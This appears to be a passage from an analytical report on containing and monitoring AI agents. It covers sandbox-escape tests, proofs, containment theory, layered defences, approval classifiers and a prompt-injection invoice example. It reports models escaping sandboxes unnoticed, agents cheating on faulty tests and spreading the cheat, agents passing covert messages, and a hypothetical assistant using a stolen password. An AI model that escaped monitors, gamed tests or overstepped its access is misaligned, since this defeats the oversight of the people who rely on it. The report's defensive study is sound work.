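In another test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, and it refused in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

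The 45% and the 3.1% are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's test measured how often the model went outside a sandbox on its own initiative, and AISI's measured how well it could do so when instructed. A model can become less inclined to escape while becoming better at it. The lower inclination helps if the danger is an overeager agent. It helps less against a malicious user or a planted instruction, because either can give the model a reason to escape, and safety then depends on the model refusing.

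*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. A payment limit works the same whether or not the agent writes down its plans, but it depends on the code that enforces it.

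### Machine-checked proofs for enforcement code

In tests quoted in Schneier's post and its comments, a model skilled at hacking broke out of standard isolation software but failed to escape a smaller design built for security.

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who says each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. However, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs per scan as the version before it, so the earlier rounds evidently missed a lot. Anderson made the same point in 1972 about teams of human hackers, and recommended proofs instead.

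A machine-checked proof is a chain of logical steps, each of which a small program can verify. The best-known example in this field is seL4, an operating system kernel. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, so hardly anyone else attempted anything similar.

AI is reducing the effort that formal verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem. A month later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the new model had written a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

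People can accept such a proof without trusting Claude's reasoning, because the checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. But they do have to read what the proof establishes. One of the library proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a set size, and it doesn't rule out wrong answers.

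Proofs also start from assumptions. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code, but it still does not cover attacks that exploit a fault in the processor, or many of Lampson's covert channels.

A proof could show that the invoice assistant's harness never sends a payment above £500, but not that £500 is the right limit, that splitting a £900 bill is acceptable, or that the account belongs to the florist. People would still have to specify what the harness should prevent.

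Within those limits, a proof holds however able the attacker is, unlike training and monitoring. If code has no memory errors, even a more able attacker can't find one. Engineers have so far proved particular properties of kernels and libraries, but an agent also relies on a mail service, a bank and a lot of unproved software in between.

### Bostrom's doubt about containment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much more extreme case, a machine far more intelligent than any person. He divides the ways of controlling it into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. ("Capability" here means ability, not a token that grants access.) This division is close to the one between system-level and model-level controls, but not identical, because deliberately keeping a machine less intelligent counts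 as capability control even though it changes the machine itself.

Bostrom suggests ways to improve containment. A machine with no network connection might still send radio signals through the electrical activity of its circuits, so its builders could put it inside a metal shield. The people who read its answers are a harder problem, because the machine has to communicate to be useful, and one much better than us at persuasion might talk someone into releasing it. Bostrom also warns that a machine might behave well while it is weak and behave differently once nobody can stop it, in which case good behaviour in containment would be poor evidence of how it would behave outside.

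Bostrom concludes that capability control is at best a temporary and supporting measure. Unless people plan to keep a superintelligent machine locked up forever, they eventually have to get its motives right.

The conclusion depends on the machine having goals its builders do not share, and on a very large gap in ability between the two. Neither condition clearly holds today. Mythos 5.2's suspicion of tests makes Bostrom's warning easier to take seriously, but noticing a test falls far short of planning to deceive the testers. However, containment has already failed without such a gap. The agents that reached the internet in July 2026 did not need superhuman intelligence, since they had plenty of time, many attempts and a flawed service to exploit.

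### The proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, try to show that no amount of careful engineering would be enough. Their argument builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. The new proof goes roughly like this:

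1. Suppose there were a program, Harm, that could always tell whether running another program would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program, $H$, that first runs $T$ on $I$, with no harm along the way, and then does something harmful.
3. $H$ reaches the harmful part only if $T$ finishes, so

$$\text{Harm}(H) = \text{yes} \iff T \text{ finishes on } I$$

4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm can't exist.

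A perfect containment program would have to know which programs to stop, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that it can't exist either.

The proof that Harm can't exist is sound, but it only rules out a test that works for every possible program. An engineer needs an answer for just one design, and can choose a design that makes the answer easy to find. The same kind of reasoning shows that no program can find every memory error in every other program, yet Claude proved that there were none in particular cases. A checker can also answer "don't know". If the builders run only programs that it proves safe, they will reject some harmless ones but never run one that could cause a kind of harm the proof covers.

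Containment doesn't require prediction either. A reference monitor could let $H$ run $T$ indefinitely and block the harmful step if it came, without a prediction of whether $T$ finishes. Builders could also stop every program after an hour, and a computer can determine whether a program finishes within an hour by running it. The monitor still has to recognise the harmful step, which is difficult because harm is hard to define, not because of the halting problem.

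For a language model, the practical obstacle is size. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive $10^{5000}$ different emails of 1,000 tokens each. No computer will ever check the model's response to all of them, although this is possible in principle because the number is finite. This is a good reason to focus on proofs about the harness, which is much smaller and simpler than the model, but it doesn't mean containment is impossible.

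### Who sets the rules

Defenders of containment argue that builders can offset a superior mind's advantage by limiting what it can do. Builders can cut its network connection, restrict its answers to a fixed format, and make sure that nobody who reads the answers has the power to release it. When people compare containment to a chess game that a weaker player is bound to lose against a grandmaster, defenders reply that the builders also choose the pieces. An ordinary player with a king and three rooks can beat anyone who has only a king. Even a few years of containment could give researchers time to improve training.

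This argument works best for narrow jobs. Suppose a machine's only task is to write mathematical proofs, and its output goes only to a proof checker. Persuasive writing can't change whether the checker accepts a proof. That removes much of Bostrom's worry about persuasion, at least until people start acting on what the machine has proved.

The comparison with chess is also limited because a chess player can't make an illegal move, while a rule in software holds only if the code enforces it. And builders may not know everything their own rules allow. OpenAI's agents, for example, left each other messages using only ordinary permission to install packages.

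Builders can rewrite the rules after a failure. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them. A testing institute can do this because it decides what its agents need.

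A company selling a general assistant has much less freedom to restrict what it can do. Customers want the assistant to read their mail, spend their money and deal with strangers, and each of these abilities makes it harder to contain. An assistant that could only answer yes or no would be easy to contain, but it couldn't do these tasks.

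## Using both kinds of control together

A company that sells a general assistant can't fully contain it or guarantee its behaviour through training, so the company uses both kinds of control. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Several controls guard against the same harm, and an attack has to get past all of them.

### What a second layer adds

The usual argument for layers, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that if they fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. Two such layers that miss 5% and 10% of attacks would together let through 0.5%.

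Without that assumption, the formula for two layers is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Suppose the first layer misses 5% of attacks and the second misses 10%. If those misses were independent, 0.5% of attacks would get through both layers. But if the second layer misses 80% of the attacks that the first one misses, 4% get through, eight times as many. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 50, and the second misses 40 of those plus 60 of the other 950. The second layer's overall miss rate is still 10%, so testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem.

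The multiplication also applies only if both layers could stop the same harm. A payment limit, however reliable, doesn't stop a mailbox from being forwarded. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that each check something different, such as the user's intent or the state of the surroundings. In such a design, every layer has to work, and strengthening one can't make up for a gap in another.

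*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the failures of real layers overlap. The test set had 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which a good control should block 560. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Layers | Miss rates alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
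| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the measured rate at which all layers miss, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge count as about 2.1. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same one.

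Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but didn't improve a stack with three judges, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught.

These figures come from a fixed set of actions, and no attacker adapted to the controls. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then try to fool the judge. Even without an attacker, the original rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an area they weren't written for. On another team's data, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between none and complete. Yang's results support mixing different kinds of control, but a developer still has to measure how well a particular combination works.

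### When layers fail together

Using the same model for two layers is risky because an unfamiliar input or a well-crafted attack may defeat both at once. Bensalem and colleagues note that using a different model for one layer only partly solves this, since leading models learn from much the same data and all the layers examine the same plan. Some actions are also hard to judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how it is measured.

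Two layers can also fail together because they read the same text. If the florist's email fools the assistant, it may also fool a judge that reads it. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this because its approval classifier never sees what the agent has read. To succeed, a planted instruction has to get past a separate scanner, hijack the agent, and then make it issue a tool call that the classifier approves.

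People and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier would have allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They refused 13.6% of commands overall, so they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their failures had been independent of the classifier's. Adding these testers as a second check would have made very little difference.

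### Cheating that spreads among agents

A company might have several agents check one another's work, but this helps less if one agent's failure makes the others more likely to fail. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. Any agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

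Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose bad code gets through only if three agents all cheat. If each cheats 7% of the time, independently of the others, bad code would get through about 0.03% of the time, but this would rise to about 6% if the second and third agents see that the first one's cheat was accepted.

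Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

In one experiment, catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 next agents cheated anyway. The reviewer filtered cheats very well, but the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass the test.

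Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

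Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. All the tasks were programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one, so cheating doesn't inevitably spread, and training may explain part of the difference between models. Cheating may also have spread among OpenAI's agents in July 2026, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board.

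### A learned control outside the acting model

Auto mode's approval classifier works in two stages, both with the same input. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action and makes the final decision. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
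|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages of its classifier flag it, which is the reverse of defence in depth. The second stage therefore removes false alarms but adds misses. Anthropic accepts the extra misses to avoid constant interruptions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

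The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The 17% comes from only 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), which doesn't give permission to overwrite the code's history.

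The classifier can also miss damage that isn't visible in the command. In one test from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, and auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The paper's own system caught this case because it runs each command in a sandbox first, which contains the damage and lets the approving model see what changed.

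Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. If the classifier misses about one overreaching action in six, something else has to limit what that action can do. A sandbox that contains no passwords provides such a limit without having to judge consent, which is where the classifier most often goes wrong. The classifier can also stop actions that a sandbox permits, such as cancelling a colleague's job on a computing cluster the agent is allowed to use. Anthropic still recommends that a person carefully review important changes to live systems.

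### Who should do what

Anthropic's engineers would design the environment first and then use the model to steer behaviour within it. They argue that the model had nothing unusual to notice in two incidents described earlier, one in which an employee pasted in an attacker's request and one in which files left through an approved address. Their argument is convincing for the first incident but less so for the second, because Claude followed instructions hidden in a malicious file, which is the kind of attack that training is meant to resist. The environment also failed in that incident.

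*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) separates the two contributions more clearly. It tested four coding agents with a gate that refused forbidden requests, and the gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral instruction file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The agents' own restraint kept attempts rare, and the gate stopped those that occurred.

The main difficulty with putting the environment first is that many rules people care about don't describe a boundary. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automatic count found a matching control for only 16.6% of the rules, and human checks suggested that even this was too high. For example, "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which a permission pattern doesn't inspect. Somebody would have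 to write a separate program to scan for passwords. Because such a program is possible, the figure reflects one product's controls more than a limit on all outside controls.

Li and Zhao argue for removing model-level defences, because defensive training damages the model's abilities and is unnecessary if an outside check can guarantee safety. But the check can't guarantee safety until someone specifies what the user has authorised, and no one yet knows how to do that for open-ended tasks.

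Removing the training would also leave the outside check with far more to catch. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against recent Claude models without extra safeguards, and in 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automatic approval switched on, the rates were zero and 5.8%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so the comparison between companies needs some caution. Still, if dropping the training raised the rate from 0.09% to 19%, the check would have to catch about 200 times as many hijacked actions. The Claude models with the low rate also do demanding work well, so an agent can resist attacks and still be useful.

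Xiang and colleagues take a middle position. They prefer fixed rules where these are enough, and would leave decisions that depend on meaning to a learned model. That model would answer narrow questions and never see the raw text of an email or web page.

One of their proposals separates recognising an instruction from deciding whether to follow it. In case B, where the florist's email also asks for the mailbox, it would work like this:

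1. The assistant reads the email and writes down every instruction it intends to follow. The list might be "pay the florist's invoice" and "forward the mailbox to this address".
2. Ordinary code looks for the source of each instruction. It finds the first in the user's request and the second in the email.
3. The code applies a policy. The strictest policy blocks every instruction from an outside source, and a looser one asks the user.
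4. To reduce the number of questions, the assistant can predict before opening the email whether it should contain instructions at all. If not, the code rejects any that turn up.
5. If outside instructions might be legitimate, such as "quote reference 4417 with your payment", the system adds the proposed step to a structured list of tasks. A judge that sees this list, but not the email, accepts or rejects the step.

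Tracing a suspicious instruction to its source also lets the system detect the attack. A model trained to ignore planted instructions might ignore an email's request for the mailbox but still use the account number in the same email. Once the code has traced the instruction to that email, it can also hold the payment, since whoever planted the instruction may have changed the number.

The first step relies on a model that has already read the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues hypothesize that training a model to list its instructions faithfully will be easier than training it to ignore every malicious one, but a model might follow an instruction it never listed.

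A more serious objection is that narrow inputs protect a judge from manipulation but don't stop it from making mistakes. Anthropic's classifier has narrow inputs and still misses about 17% of overreaching actions. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching these actions, so giving it more to read isn't an easy fix.

All three groups could accept a fixed limit on a payment. They disagree about tasks whose limits nobody can write in advance. For those tasks, Xiang and colleagues have the most workable answer, because Li and Zhao's check would have no grant to enforce.

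### The controls compared

The table below applies each control to the three invoices and to one example of each remaining source of harm. Case B is the example of prompt injection. The harmful user asks the assistant to pay a friend for work nobody did. The overeager assistant finds that its payment tool is broken and logs in to another account with a password from an old email. In the last column, the assistant pays the wrong one of two confirmed florists.

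"Stops" means the control prevents the harm if it works as designed. "Limits" means it makes the harm rarer or smaller. The table assumes that the florist is already a confirmed payee, that the harness blocks any action that no rule allows, and that the labels accept an account number only if it matches the list. With a new florist, the rules and labels would hold the payment in cases A and C until the user confirmed the account.

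The classifier misses the harmful user because it treats the user's request as permission. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction was in the user's message. Anthropic designed the classifier to block certain actions even when the user requests them, but an ordinary payment isn't one of them. The sandbox does badly because the assistant needs the mail service and the bank in all of these examples. The sandbox would do much better against a malicious attachment.

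| Control | A: genuine invoice | B: planted instruction | C: thief's account | Harmful user | Overeager assistant | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Nearly always pays | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Approval classifier | Nearly always pays | Limits | Misses | Misses | Limits | Misses |
| Permission rules and capabilities | Pays | Stops | Stops | Limits | Stops | Limits |
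| Information-flow labels | Pays | Stops | Stops | Misses | Limits | Misses |
| Paired models with a fixed plan | Pays if the plan fits | Stops | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses |
| Sandbox | Pays | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
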